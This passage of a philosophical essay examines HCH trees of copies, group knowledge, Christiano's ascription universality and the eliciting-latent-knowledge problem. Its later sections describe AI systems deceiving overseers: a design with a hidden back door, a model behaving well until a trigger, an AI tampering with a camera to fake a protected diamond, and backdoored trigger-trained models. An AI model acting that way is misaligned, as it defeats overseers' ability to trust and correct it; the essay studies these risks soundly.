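The model in *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) is closer to weak HCH. It can pause, pass a sub-question to a fresh instance of itself, and continue once it has the answer. The new instance receives only the sub-question, and the paused one receives only the answer. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) distinguishes the complete sequence, which is everything the instances have written, from the part the model reads at each step, which is only the current instance's own work. A person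 could therefore read the whole record afterwards, although the model never does.

### A million small steps

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, divided a task much more finely. They used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the puzzle takes at least 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. The researchers gave each move to a separate call of a small model, gpt-4.1-mini. Each call received a general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and returned the next move and the resulting position for the next call to use.

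This is a chain rather than a tree, and a single mistake anywhere would ruin the solution. If each call were wrong once in 1,000 times, the chain would contain about 1,000 mistakes. The researchers therefore asked for several answers at each step and accepted the first one to get three votes ahead of every other. If a call is right with probability p, there is only one wrong answer to compete with, and mistakes are independent, the right answer gets k votes ahead first with probability

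pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ).

With p = 0.999 and a lead of k = 3, the wrong answer wins about once in a billion steps, so the whole chain has a 99.9% chance of being correct. A lead of two would lower that chance to about 35%.

The system solved the puzzle without a mistake. Errors by individual calls were not fully independent, since one step took 18 rounds of voting, and the researchers made them less correlated by discarding answers that were too long or in the wrong format. The researchers also supplied the strategy, so the experiment tested whether the calls could follow a strategy, not whether they could find one. Every call received the whole strategy, but none received the list of moves that solved the puzzle.

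## Who in the tree knows the answer

When Ought's tree of copies works out that 351 × 5,019 is 1,761,669, four things might know the product: a leaf copy, the root copy, the whole tree, and a model trained to imitate the tree.

A leaf copy usually knows only a part. The helper who did the final addition knows the sum, but he has never seen the number 351, so he has no belief about what 351 times anything equals.

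The root copy knows the product. He has the question, the sub-questions and the replies, and he understands why the replies together give the answer, because he split the question himself. He relies on his helpers for the sums, but he has better grounds for trusting them than most people have for trusting a colleague, since they are copies of him and he knows how carefully he does sums. He can also check quickly whether the product is divisible by 9, as it must be because the digits of 351 add up to 9. The digits of 1,761,669 add up to 36, so it passes. A random wrong number would fail this test eight times out of nine.

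If several workers take turns as the root copy, the one who writes the final reply knows the product as long as he can still see the question and the replies in the workspace.

We can also say that the whole tree knows the product, even on a summative account, because the copy who decides what the tree returns knows it. No copy has done the whole calculation, so none has what Habgood-Coote and Tanswell call knowledge from proving. But at least one copy knows the product, so the plain tree is not an example of a group that knows something no member knows.

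The trained model returns 1,761,669 without asking any sub-questions. Christiano's *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018, republished from his original post) distinguishes two such models. One predicts what a human would say after consulting that same model, and the other predicts what the ideal tree would say. Christiano expects the first to make worse predictions but to be easier to build. Either model succeeds by matching what somebody would say. If Hugh thought that 7 × 8 was 54, a perfect imitation of him would return 54. A model could therefore give Hugh's answers very well without any view of its own about numbers. If it also multiplies reliably, it may meet Pritchard's condition that the knower's own ability explains the success. But knowledge also requires belief, and people disagree about whether such models have beliefs.

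The same post describes a market-based version of HCH, in which a market predicts what a human will say after consulting that market. The market's answer might match no trader's own forecast, much as a court that votes on each premise separately can reach a verdict that none of its judges accepts.

### Answers that no copy has in mind

With a small change to the multiplication tree, the root copy no longer knows the answer. Suppose he receives the final sum as a pointer, #4, and returns #4 without opening it. He knows that the text behind #4 gives the product, but he hasn't seen the number. The helper who wrote the text knows the sum but doesn't know that it is the product of 351 and 5,019. So nobody in the tree believes that 351 × 5,019 = 1,761,669, although the person who asked the question will read that answer.

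The root copy resembles Lackey's woman with the unopened letter, except that he knows which question the letter answers. He could open #4 in a second, but he might not have time to read a longer answer. If the tree has sorted a list of a million names, reading it at one name a second would take him more than 11 days. The root model that Zhang and colleagues built can be in a similar position when it returns a stored text.

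In *meta-execution*, another design that Ought reviews, no copy reads the whole question. Take the request "Read this book and tell me why x did y." One copy sees that the request, #1, is a question that starts with word #2 and continues with words #3. Another opens #2 and finds a word that starts with letter #4. A third opens #4 and finds "R". The copies decide what to do next by examining the request in tiny pieces, partly because a text that would make a person malfunction may be harmless in pieces. If this worked, the tree could correctly explain why a character betrayed his brother even though no copy knew who either of them was.

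In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018), the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky recalls Christiano describing a less extreme version, in which people live for a single day and pass around one another's phone numbers, and nobody has any idea of the overall picture. Yudkowsky calls this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment about a man who knows no Chinese but follows written rules so well that his replies read like a Chinese speaker's. Searle concluded that following such rules is not understanding.

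The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* describes the *systems reply*, according to which the man does not understand the story he is answering questions about but is part of a system that does. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules, do everything in his head and still not understand Chinese. This answer does not carry over easily to HCH, because no copy could memorise the work of a billion others, but that is no reason to think that the tree understands anything.

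Yudkowsky accepts that a system can understand what its parts do not, but he doubts that Christiano's copies could produce such a system without blindly running a program. He asks how copies who start the day knowing only arithmetic, and can learn algebra by the evening, could ever invent Hessian-free optimisation, a method of training neural networks that depends on calculus. Even if they did, the root copy could read every word of the result without understanding it, just as Hardwig may be sure that a sentence about quarks is true without knowing what it means.

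The time each copy has also matters. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post thinks that copies with a week each could learn what the tree had found so far and then add to it, but doubts that ten million copies with ten minutes each could match one scientist with a week, unless they worked as "human transistors". The ten million have about 10,000 times as long in total, but none has time to take in the others' results. Another commenter suggests spreading a theory over several people. One person holds constraint A, another holds constraint B, and the theory is that only reality satisfies both. Whoever coordinates these two would have the theory only as a pair of pointers.

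Suppose the answer is a 300-page plan for a city's water supply, and 300 copies each wrote one page. The root copy wrote the table of contents and returned the pages unread. If he has good reason to trust the writers, he may know *that* the plan will work, but he does not know *what* the plan is. Each writer knows what one page says. Similarly, when Meyerson and colleagues obtained a million-move solution to the Towers of Hanoi, no call to the model received the whole list of moves.

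Each writer may know that their own page is right even though nobody, not even the group, is entitled to believe that the whole plan is right. If each of the plan's 300 pages is 99% likely to be sound and the errors are independent, the chance that all of them are sound is only 5%. Raising that chance to 97% would require each page to be 99.99% likely to be sound.

### What epistemic logic says about identical copies

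Distributed knowledge looks like the natural way to describe an answer that no copy holds. For copies of one person, however, it turns out to be the same as individual knowledge. The argument applies the standard definitions to HCH and is not a result from the literature on HCH:

1. Before the question arrives, all m copies have the same information, so they have the same accessibility relation: R_1 = R_2 = … = R_m = R.
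2. The group's relation is the intersection of its members' relations: R_G = R ∩ R ∩ … ∩ R = R.
3. D_G p and K_i p therefore depend on the same worlds, so they are equivalent for every copy i.

A billion copies therefore have the same distributed knowledge as one. All levels from distributed to common knowledge coincide, as they do for the processors that share a memory in Halpern and Moses, because in this logic anyone who knows p also knows that he knows it.

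Logical omniscience also means that each copy counts as knowing the product from the start. *Probabilistic Algorithmic Knowledge* calls this *implicit* knowledge.

But the copies do not stay identical. Halpern and Moses let an agent's knowledge depend on its history, meaning the information it started with and what it has observed since. Once the root copy sends out his sub-questions, the copies' histories differ, and so do their relations. The intersection of those relations can then rule out more possibilities than any one copy can.

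This matters when the question comes with evidence. If the copies divide up a detective novel, one may read that the butler had the only key to the study and another that the murderer locked the study with its key. Together they have distributed knowledge of who the murderer is before any copy has worked it out. Pointers can prevent this, because a copy who opens one may see a sentence without learning which book it is from. If no copy knows that both clues come from the same novel, the murderer's identity is not distributed knowledge. Only the system that delivers the messages connects the clues, and it is not a member of the group in the logic. But in the multiplication example, the copies learn from the messages only who received which question and what he replied. There are no worlds in which the product is different, so the messages cannot rule any out.

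The logic therefore misses the computation that the tree contributes to arithmetic. Algorithmic knowledge, which depends on what an agent's algorithm returns, captures it. Suppose someone claims to have the product of two 100-digit numbers. Hugh needs 10,000 single-digit multiplications to check it by the usual school method. At one a second, these would take him nearly three hours, not counting the additions. Given 15 minutes, Hugh alone returns "don't know", but a large enough tree returns "yes".

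*Probabilistic Algorithmic Knowledge* also allows an agent to explicitly know p and "if p, then q" without explicitly knowing q. This can happen when a copy runs out of time before the last step. *Deductive Algorithmic Knowledge* models *feasible* knowledge, which requires an efficient algorithm. A tree that needed ten times as many copies for every extra digit would not give anyone feasible knowledge of long products.

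None of this settles who knows the answer. We could attribute the algorithm to the root copy, since he can call on helpers, or to the whole tree. If he returns #4 without opening it, the tree's algorithm still gives the right answer, although no copy believes it. Whether the tree then knows the answer depends on what else a group needs in order to know something.

### What the accounts of group knowledge imply

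In a plain tree, a copy receives a question and sends a reply, and most copies never learn who else is working on the problem. They have not jointly committed to anything, so on Gilbert's account the tree has no collective belief.

Hugh might resolve, before anyone copies him, to stand by whatever the root copy returns. Every copy would then begin with this resolution, and it would be common knowledge among them. But each copy could drop it by changing his mind, so it would not be a joint commitment, which nobody can cancel alone. Copies who can message each other could make a joint commitment to the root copy's answer, as followers can to whatever their leader says. They would still need good grounds for that answer for it to count as knowledge.

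Bird's account fits the tree better in some ways. The tree produces statements that its copies use in further inquiry. It is less clear that the tree has a truth filter. Ought warns that if the root copy makes a mistake, the overall answer will be wrong, and that more calls make it more likely that at least one fails. The root copy's test with nines is a small filter, and a system could also have copies check each other's work.

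Such checks are weaker than peer review because a referee may notice what an author has missed, while a copy has the same blind spots as the person he is checking. If Hugh thinks that 7 × 8 is 54, every copy will approve that answer. Repeating the question corrects only errors that vary between attempts. Meyerson and colleagues' voting worked because most of their model's errors varied in this way.

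Bird's scientists depend on each other's skills, but the copies depend on each other for time, since any of them could do any other's job. In Durkheim's terms, they have as much mechanical solidarity as a group can have, because they share all their views and values. They also have organic solidarity if doing different jobs is enough for it, and in that case a tree with checks can know an answer that no copy has read. Ought mentions that a system could save every reply and return it whenever the same question came up again. A saved reply could outlast all the copies who worked on it, as Dr N's paper outlasted its readers.

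Under Lackey's account, the answer depends on who the operative members are. The root copy is the obvious choice, because he alone decides what the tree returns, and Lackey allows a single member to be enough. The plain tree can then have a justified belief about the product. But if all the copies were operative, one believer among a billion would hardly be the significant percentage that the account requires.

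Under Lackey's full-disclosure requirement, the root copy's belief can also be justified when the tree's is not. Suppose a helper lost his place in the sum and sent back a number he was unsure of, without saying so. The root copy has no reason to doubt the number, but full disclosure would reveal the helper's doubts. Ought instructs each copy to return whatever is most helpful to the copy who called on him, which plausibly requires him to mention such doubts. When the root copy returns #4 unopened, the tree does not know the product on Lackey's account, because no copy believes the answer.

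Habgood-Coote and Tanswell's cumulative reading gives a different result. The tree knows the product even if the root copy never opens #4, because each helper knows the answer to his own sub-question and the root copy knows how the sub-questions fit together. Their account also applies to the 300-page plan, as long as the root copy's table of contents reflects a real understanding of how the pages fit together. It does not apply to meta-execution, because knowing that a word begins with "R" is not knowing part of the reason why x did y.

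If the copies exist for only a day, as Yudkowsky describes them, there is also a problem of membership, because the writers of the plan's early pages may be gone by the time someone finishes the last one. To say that the tree knows the plan, we would have to count those writers as members, just as Habgood-Coote and Tanswell would have to count dead mathematicians. Otherwise part of the plan exists only as text.

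Hiller and Randall's account is the most permissive, because it requires only an epistemic structure that suits its purpose and works properly. The tree exists to answer questions, so on their account it can know an answer in any of the designs.

| Design | Does a copy know the answer? | Gilbert | Bird | Lackey | Habgood-Coote and Tanswell | Hiller and Randall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain tree | Yes, the root copy | No | Only with checks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
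| Root copy returns the product unread | No | No | Only with checks | No | Yes | Yes |
| Copies see only letters and pointers | No | No | Only with checks | No | No | Yes |
| Plan with one page per copy | Only their own pages | No | Only with checks | No | Yes, while the writers exist | Yes |

The table assumes that the answers are true, that the root copy is the only operative member in Lackey's sense, and that the copies' different jobs meet Bird's requirement.

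The accounts differ most on the product that the root copy returns unread, even though everyone can agree on what each copy believes. The dispute is about whether a correct answer counts as knowledge only if someone believes it, and the tree gives no new reason to drop that requirement. Hiller and Randall's verdict is the hardest to accept, because the structure they describe would work equally well if simple machines replaced all the copies. Habgood-Coote and Tanswell's verdict on the unread product is easier to accept, because people understand every part of the answer and how the parts fit together.

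### One thinker or a group?

Someone might object that copies of one person are a single thinker spread over many places, not a group. A person who multiplies 351 by 5,019 on paper writes down a partial product, forgets how she got it, and reads it again a minute later, but nobody says that a group did the calculation. The root copy treats his helpers' replies in much the same way. Christiano also introduced HCH as a stand-in for the judgment one person would reach after much more thought.

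The comparison works well for the plain tree, but it makes little difference there, because the root copy knows the product either way. He knows it by testimony if the copies are separate people, and by something like consulting his own notes if they are one thinker. Pritchard would instead say that the helpers have become part of the root copy's own thinking, since nobody could work more closely with colleagues than with copies of himself.

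The copies stop resembling one thinker once they receive different questions. One may read an argument that convinces him of a claim while another reads a rebuttal and rejects it. Two people can disagree this way without either being irrational, but a single thinker who held both beliefs would contradict himself.

A copy's history can also branch. In Ought's notation, @1 stands for the state of a copy at one moment. The root copy can send a follow-up message to @1 and later send a different one to the same @1. This creates two successors with the same past, neither of which knows about the other's conversation. Ought notes that nobody can do this with a real human, and suggests instead using different workers who read the same workspace.

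Language models that call themselves raise the same question. In *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, one trained model does all the work, but in many separate contexts, so the number of thinkers depends on whether we count the model or its contexts.

The objection would not solve the harder cases even if it were right. If an author has spent 30 years on a reference book and forgotten most of it, we might say that she still knows what is in it, because she once had each page in mind and could quickly relearn it. But no copy ever had more than one page of the 300-page plan in mind, and calling the copies one thinker does not create a mind that combined the pages. It is better to treat them as a group, though an unusual one whose members have the same abilities and make the same mistakes.

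### What HCH is for

People who write about HCH use it for at least three purposes, and who needs to know the answer depends on the purpose.

Some people use HCH to define a person's enlightened judgment. Nobody can check this definition against examples, because no one has had a million years to think about a question. We can only ask whether it fits what we mean by such a judgment, for example that it should reflect many sides of a question and should not change without new information. Under this definition, the root copy ought to understand the answer he returns. A judgment belongs to someone who has considered the matter, so it would be strange to call a plan that Hugh returned unread his enlightened judgment about the water supply. Christiano agrees in his replies to Yudkowsky that the tree does no better than a human allowed to think for as long as he likes. But a human who thought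 for that long would have followed his own reasoning, while the root copy may not have followed the reasoning behind his answer.

Others treat HCH as a design for a system that would do what people want, if anyone could build it or something close to it. Yudkowsky argues that an agent's good intentions govern only what the agent understands, so a system that understands things its copies do not will not inherit their good intentions. He therefore sees an answer that no copy understands as a serious problem. Christiano replies that he never relied on the idea that a system made of well-meaning parts must be well-meaning. He thinks harmful behaviour comes from particular pressures within a system, and he hopes to combine the copies without introducing those pressures. If he is right, no copy has to know the whole answer, but somebody needs good reason to believe that the pressures are absent.

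HCH can also serve as a model of computation, like the abstract machines that computer scientists use to study which problems a method can solve. A researcher then replaces Hugh with a simple procedure and asks what a tree of such procedures could compute. This is the natural setting for algorithmic knowledge, and nobody in the tree has to believe anything. If the procedure is Saunders's table of responses, the tree contains no copies of Hugh who could know the answer. The team that wrote the table understands its entries but may never have considered the question the tree answers.

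## Comparing what systems believe without defining knowledge

The accounts of group knowledge differ on whether a tree of copies knows an answer that no copy has read. Christiano wanted to say, without settling that question, when such a tree is better informed than some other system. In *Towards formalizing universality*, posted by January 2019, he writes that he has "no idea how to define knowledge or justified belief", so he compares sets of beliefs instead.

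He could not just compare how much information each system has, because he is especially interested in what different systems infer from the same data. This matters for HCH, whose copies start with the same information as Hugh and can add only what they work out.

### Finding out what a system believes

Christiano ascribes beliefs to a question-answering system by asking it questions. If someone asks whether there are infinitely many twin primes and it answers "probably, though it's hard to be sure", he takes that to be its belief. He admits that this is not a general test of belief, because it would fail for someone who spoke only Spanish or answered dishonestly.

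By this test, the multiplication tree believes that 351 × 5,019 = 1,761,669 even if the root copy returns the product without reading it, because the tree gives that answer when we ask. The result of Christiano's procedure does not depend on whether any copy has the answer in mind.

Other computations may not answer questions at all, so Christiano considers every reasonable way of ascribing beliefs to them. He gives several examples:

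- We can treat a chess program as trying to win and ask what it would have to believe for its moves to make sense. It might believe that Black wins a certain line of play.
- We can ask how a program's behaviour depends on the facts. Suppose a program returns 1 when given the number 113,327, but would have returned 0 if that number had been composite. We might then say that it "knows" 113,327 is prime.
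- We can ascribe beliefs to one part of a program, or ascribe different beliefs in different conditions. A system that answers differently in English and Spanish could have two sets of beliefs.

The primality example has the same problem as the three scientists' proof in epistemic logic. The number 113,327 is prime in every possible world, so it is unclear what it means to say what the program would have done if the number had been composite. Christiano doesn't know whether anyone can make this precise.

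Christiano also thinks different methods would ascribe different beliefs even to the same person, and he doesn't assume that one of these methods finds a system's real beliefs. One reader objected that a system's outputs don't determine its beliefs unless we first assume how its reasoning goes wrong. Christiano can accept this, because a well-informed system has to do at least as well as the beliefs that *any* reasonable method ascribes.

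He does not define "reasonable", but the ascription must not add knowledge that the system lacks. For example, a program that always prints "yes" will print "yes" if we ask whether Fermat's last theorem is true. If we credit it with knowing the theorem, we are relying on what mathematicians found out, not on anything the program found out.

### Epistemic dominance

Asking which of two sets of beliefs is more accurate about every question is a poor way to compare them, because even someone who learns a true fact will become less accurate about some questions. For example, a forecaster who sees dark clouds may raise her estimate of the chance of rain from 70% to 90% on a day that stays dry.

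Christiano therefore asks which set of beliefs an observer would trust after learning about both. This relation is *epistemic dominance*. Beliefs E₁ dominate beliefs E₂, from the standpoint of an observer with beliefs E, if

E[X | Φ(E₁, E₂)] = E[E₁[X] | Φ(E₁, E₂)]

for every bounded quantity X and every suitable property Φ. The symbols mean the following:

- X is anything with a numerical value that stays within fixed limits. For rain, X can be 1 if it rains tomorrow and 0 if it doesn't.
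- E₁[X] is the value that the first set of beliefs leads one to expect for X. If X is rain, this is the first forecaster's probability of rain.
- Φ(E₁, E₂) is a piece of information about the two sets of beliefs, such as "the first forecaster says about 50% and the second about 70%".
- The bar means "given that". The left side is what the observer expects X to be once she has this information, and the right side is what she expects the first forecaster's estimate to be.

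Suppose Ruth forecasts rain using a barometer and a satellite picture, while Sam has only the barometer. The four combinations of readings are equally likely.

| Barometer | Satellite picture | Ruth's forecast | Sam's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Cloud | 90% | 70% |
| Low | Clear | 50% | 70% |
| High | Cloud | 30% | 20% |
| High | Clear | 10% | 20% |

Olga, the observer, has not seen either instrument, but she knows how both forecasters work and agrees with the figures in the table. If she learns that Ruth says about 50% and Sam about 70%, she can tell that the barometer is low and the sky is clear. She then puts the chance of rain at 50%, as Ruth does, and Sam's forecast makes no difference to hers.

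Suppose instead that Olga learns only that Sam says about 70%. The chance of rain is then the average of 90% and 50%, or 70%. She also expects Ruth's forecast to be 70% on average, so the two sides of the equation are equal again. Ruth's beliefs about rain therefore dominate Sam's from Olga's standpoint. Sam's do not dominate Ruth's, because when Ruth says 50% and Sam says 70%, Olga does not expect Sam to be right.

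If Ruth loses her barometer, neither forecaster dominates the other. Ruth now gives a 60% chance of rain when she sees cloud and 30% when she doesn't. If Olga hears 60% from Ruth and 70% from Sam, she can infer that there is cloud and that the barometer is low, so she puts the chance of rain at 90%. Olga has combined their evidence, and a group's distributed knowledge is defined as what its members would know if they did the same.

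Christiano limits Φ to "nice" properties. Each must be simple to define, and whenever it holds, a finite number of the forecasters' estimates, known to a finite precision, must be enough to show that it does. This allows "Ruth says between 49% and 51%" but excludes "Ruth says exactly 50%". He isn't sure this is the right condition, and he notes that problems arise when X depends on the forecasters. For example, if X is 1 when Ruth's estimate of X is below one half and 0 otherwise, her estimate is always wrong, so Olga can never trust her about X.

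Dominance also depends on how a system reached its beliefs. Two programs might both return 391 for 17 × 23, one by multiplying and the other because somebody guessed the number and typed it in. If Olga knew this about the programs but did not know the product, she could trust the first and not the second. So the definition still relies on something like justification, but the observer judges what counts. Christiano hopes that a better definition will deal with justified belief directly, though he notes that philosophers have worked on very similar problems without making enough progress for his purposes.

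### Why HCH would need to be universal

No fixed system can dominate every computation, because some computations will always be more sophisticated than it. Christiano therefore considers a family of question-answering systems, A[·], with one system A[C] for each computation C. More complex computations get more powerful systems. The family is *ascription universal*, from an observer's standpoint, if for every C, the beliefs that A[C] states when asked dominate those that any reasonable method ascribes to C.

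A[C] should need only slightly more power than C. In a reply to a reader, Christiano says the goal is for HCH with a budget k times as large, plus some advice, to dominate HCH without the advice. In one version, a tree of copies rates every possible piece of advice by how informative it would be about the question, and another tree uses the best one to answer the question. Nobody could rate all possible advice in practice, so the system might instead use C as a hint, for example by inspecting a model and its training data.

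Christiano thinks the alignment of iterated amplification, the plan to train models with help from earlier models, largely depends on whether HCH is ascription universal. A person with model assistants judges a new model's work and may miss something the new model knows. For instance, if the model proposes a computer design with a back door, an overseer who cannot find the back door may reward the design. In another of Christiano's examples, a model that is supposed to write original fiction copies a book its overseer has never read.

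His argument that universality would prevent this goes roughly as follows:

1. The overseer rewards each action according to how good it expects the results to be.
2. In situations like those in training, the model chooses the action with the highest reward.
3. The overseer therefore expects that action to turn out better than the alternatives.
4. If the overseer dominates the model from our standpoint, we expect this too, even after learning what the model believes.

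This does not guarantee that a model will never trick its overseer. Christiano accepts that a computation might sometimes get lucky with an assumption that seems silly to the overseer but turns out to be right. The argument implies only that we have no reason to expect this. Someone could also search through many computations until they found one that could fool the overseer, so the overseer would then have to dominate the whole search.

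The second step assumes that the model keeps behaving as it did in training. A model might behave well until it receives the factors of a particular enormous number, which nobody can calculate during training. An overseer could know everything such a model currently believes and still not know what it would do after receiving those factors.

### What the tree would have to understand

An overseer cannot ignore a method just because nobody understands why it works. Christiano imagines a computation that searches through simple programs for one that labels pictures correctly, then runs that program on a new picture. We might say that the program believes the picture contains a curve typical of dogs. Since the program has a good record, we have reason to trust this belief, so HCH needs to arrive at it too.

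The easiest case is a program that reasons from statements we can read, such as "Bob's eyes are more likely to twitch when he is lying". HCH can calculate how well these statements explain past data, conclude that they are probably true, and follow the program's deductions.

A program that predicts events by simulating every atom in a room is a harder case. If Alice and Bob are in the room, we might ascribe many beliefs about them to the program, though it describes only atoms. HCH would have to find a rule that translates facts about atoms into facts about people. Christiano hopes that finding this rule would not be much harder than finding the simulation.

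Christiano worries most about methods that are unlike human reasoning and just seem to work. An argument for why such a method is reliable might be much longer than the method, or might not exist. HCH would have to learn from the method's record both that it works and what its internal numbers mean. He thinks a sufficiently sophisticated reasoner could probably do this, but he calls his discussion speculative.

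### What the definition leaves out

Dominance is always relative to an observer, who cannot fully trust a system that lacks some of the information she has. Christiano says that a debate judged by Alice cannot be universal from his standpoint unless he believes she knows everything he knows. A company's engineers might therefore have good reason to trust an overseer that its customers have good reason to doubt.

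A reader pointed out that the observer might know something trivial that nobody else could, such as a random number she has just thought of. He suggested the weaker condition that once the observer knows the first system's estimate of X, learning more about the two sets of beliefs must not change her own estimate.

A reply on the same page shows that this does not solve the problem. Suppose Olga knows she will receive box 1, but not what is in it. Ruth knows that box 1 contains £100 and box 2 is empty, but not which box Olga will get, so she expects Olga to receive £50. If Olga learns only this estimate, she has no reason to expect £100. She does expect it once she learns what Ruth believes about box 1. Ruth fails even the weaker test because she lacks a fact that Olga has.

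Low-bandwidth HCH has this problem too. It limits the messages each copy of the person can receive, to protect him from harmful text. These limits also remove knowledge and skills that he can use only when he sees a lot at once. The tree therefore cannot be universal from the standpoint of anyone who still has them.

We could judge the limited tree from the standpoint of someone with equally limited knowledge, but one reader saw no reason to trust that person's judgement over his own. Christiano replied that, for example, we should be fairly happy with an AI system if a person who knew little chemistry would expect it to produce good results, even though it might cause a disaster that a chemist could have predicted. He sees the need for such comparisons as a flaw in his definition, which he expected to replace.

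A system's stated beliefs may also leave out beliefs that its parts hold, as when a helper does not pass on his doubts. Christiano expects that in a large enough group of people, some ideas will survive and spread at the expense of others. He thinks this could produce systems within the group that have beliefs of their own, and he wants a universal system to dominate those beliefs too. Perhaps none of the people would hold these beliefs, so asking each person might not reveal them. Christiano does not say how to find such systems, and it is hard to know whether an overseer dominates beliefs that nobody has identified.

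### Two definitions under one name

Hubinger (2019), in *Nuances with ascription universality*, calls a system ascription universal if its explicit beliefs give us as much information as any other way of ascribing beliefs to it. This definition compares what a system tells us with what else we might find in the same system, whereas Christiano compares one system with another. A system that plans to deceive its programmers fails Hubinger's test because its answers leave out the plan.

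In October 2019, a reader asked how the two definitions were connected. A light-sensitive streetlight seems to pass Hubinger's test, though nobody would want one to oversee an AI system. If the light is on, the streetlight believes that it is dark outside, and it has no other beliefs to find.

The definitions are closer if we apply Christiano's test to a single system and ask whether its stated beliefs dominate any other beliefs we might ascribe to it. This is roughly Hubinger's test, except that dominance also requires the observer to trust the system about every quantity. The streetlight fails this requirement because it has views on almost nothing. A good overseer has to be well informed as well as honest, because an honest system can still be ignorant.

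Christiano agreed that Hubinger's definition differed from his. In his reply under *Nuances with ascription universality*, he called it "probably a better approach in the long run", though harder to use in his own arguments.

Hubinger's main worry applies to both definitions. Suppose a table lists every answer a deceptive system would give. The table does no reasoning, so there may be no hidden beliefs to ascribe to it, but its answers are just as deceptive. A similar problem could arise when a powerful system trains a simpler one to imitate it. Christiano replied that we should look at the process that produced the table. A developer using either definition would therefore have to understand how a system was trained as well as how it works now.

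### Eliciting latent knowledge

Christiano later studied the narrower problem of how to train a model to report what it has already worked out. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains the problem with an imaginary building that protects a diamond. An AI system controls the building's machinery. Its predictor forecasts what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and the system chooses a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people. That sequence might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera.

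The predictor seems to "know" about the tampering, since otherwise it could not have predicted what the camera would show. The report keeps "know" in quotation marks. In the abstract of a talk on the problem, Christiano says that solving even the straightforward cases, where there is little doubt about what a model knows, would help a great deal.

The obvious approach is to add a *reporter*, a part of the model that answers questions, and train it on cases where people are sure of the answers. Training might produce either of two reporters:

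- A *direct translator* converts the predictor's picture of the world into human terms. Asked whether the diamond is still there, it says no if the predictor's calculations imply that someone has taken it.
- A *human simulator* works out what a person would believe after watching the video. It says yes if the video would fool a person.

Both give the same answers in training, so the training data can't be used to tell them apart. If the people who label the data make mistakes, the human simulator does better because it copies those mistakes.

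The report came from the Alignment Research Center, which held a contest for solutions in early 2022. According to its *ELK prize results*, the center received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000. Prizes went to proposals that survived the counterexamples the center had listed by then, so a winning proposal did not necessarily solve the problem.

One group of proposals rewarded reporters whose answers change when the world changes but the video does not. A bad reporter could pass this test by choosing randomly among situations that fit the video, using the predictor's internal state as the source of randomness. Another proposal penalised a reporter for changing its answers a lot when the predictor's state changes only a little. But if the predictor stores its beliefs as sentences, adding the word "not" changes its state only a little and reverses a sentence's meaning,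 so an honest reporter would have to change its answer a lot.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a theorem about this difficulty in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They represent an AI system's beliefs as a model of what causes what, and call an answer honest if it is the most probable answer under that model. An honest answer can therefore be false. For example, a football referee who wrongly thinks his linesmen have taken bribes is honest when he overrules their correct call.

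In one of their examples, an engineer labels pieces of code as correct or incorrect, and developers train a system on the labels. Even if every label is right, the system may learn to predict the engineer's label rather than whether the code is correct. The two differ when the code has a fault too subtle for the engineer to notice.

Friedl and colleagues prove that this risk remains whenever the evaluator would make a mistake in some situation outside training and the training method does not favor one fully capable system over another. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that a system can learn to predict, every fully capable system becomes dishonest. The first result shows that a dishonest system is possible, but not how likely it is. Both results assume that people and the system describe the world with the same variables. *ARC's first technical report*, from the Alignment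 Research Center, describes translating between an AI's model of the world and a human's as the core difficulty. These results show that part of the problem would remain even without that difficulty.

The theorem covers training that depends only on a system's behaviour. Friedl and colleagues suggest that developers might also use what they can learn from its internal workings. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from “Quirky” Language Models* (2023) extends the 2021 approach using models with hidden knowledge, so that researchers can test ways of finding it. Friedl and colleagues also cite work from 2025 on training language models to explain the activity inside neural networks.

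Researchers can't test whether such methods detect deception without cases in which they already know that a model believes one thing and says another. Smith and Chughtai (2025) argue that creating these cases is the main obstacle to research on AI deception. They discuss models that Hubinger and others trained in 2024 to misbehave only when a certain trigger appears. Such a model might be hiding what it believes, or it might just respond to the trigger as a streetlight does to darkness. Smith and Chughtai think it is difficult at best to tell what current language models believe, and that there may sometimes be no definite answer.

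Christiano's definition avoids this choice by requiring an overseer to do at least as well as every reasonable ascription of beliefs. Researchers testing a lie detector still have to choose, because they must decide which of a model's statements to count as lies.

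## Whether an answer can be trusted if nobody knows it

Someone who asks a tree of copies a question gets a written answer and has to decide whether to believe it. Philosophers call what people learn by taking someone's word *knowledge by testimony*, and they disagree about whether the speaker must have that knowledge too.

On the *transmission* view, testimony only passes on knowledge that the speaker has. Graham and Bachman (2019), in *Counterexamples to Testimonial Transmission*, compare relying on a speaker who doesn't know the answer to relying on a friend who is as broke as you are to pay your bar bill. On the *generation* view, a hearer can learn something from a speaker who does not know it. If the transmission view is right, nobody can learn an answer from a group's testimony unless the group, or someone in it, knows the answer.

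### The teacher who does not believe her lesson

Lackey's best-known case against the transmission view is about Stella, a primary school teacher. She is a creationist by faith, but she admits that the scientific evidence supports evolution and thinks it is her duty to teach what the evidence supports. She reads reliable books, writes careful notes and tells her class that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*. The children believe her and seem to know it, although Stella does not know it herself because she does not believe it.

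The philosopher Paul Faulkner replies that Stella only passes on what biologists know. On his weaker version of the transmission view, the last speaker may lack the knowledge as long as somebody earlier in the chain had it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Epistemological Problems of Testimony* also list Michael Dummett and Elizabeth Fricker as holding a version of this view. Lackey instead thinks the children know because Stella's statements are reliable, no matter who first made the discovery.

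To test Faulkner's reply, we need a case in which nobody in the chain of testimony already knows the fact. Peter Graham imagined another creationist teacher, Mr Jones, who finds a fossil on a school trip. He correctly works out what evolutionary theory implies about it and tells the children that an extinct creature lived there millions of years ago. Nobody knew this before, and Jones doesn't know it either, because he doesn't believe it.

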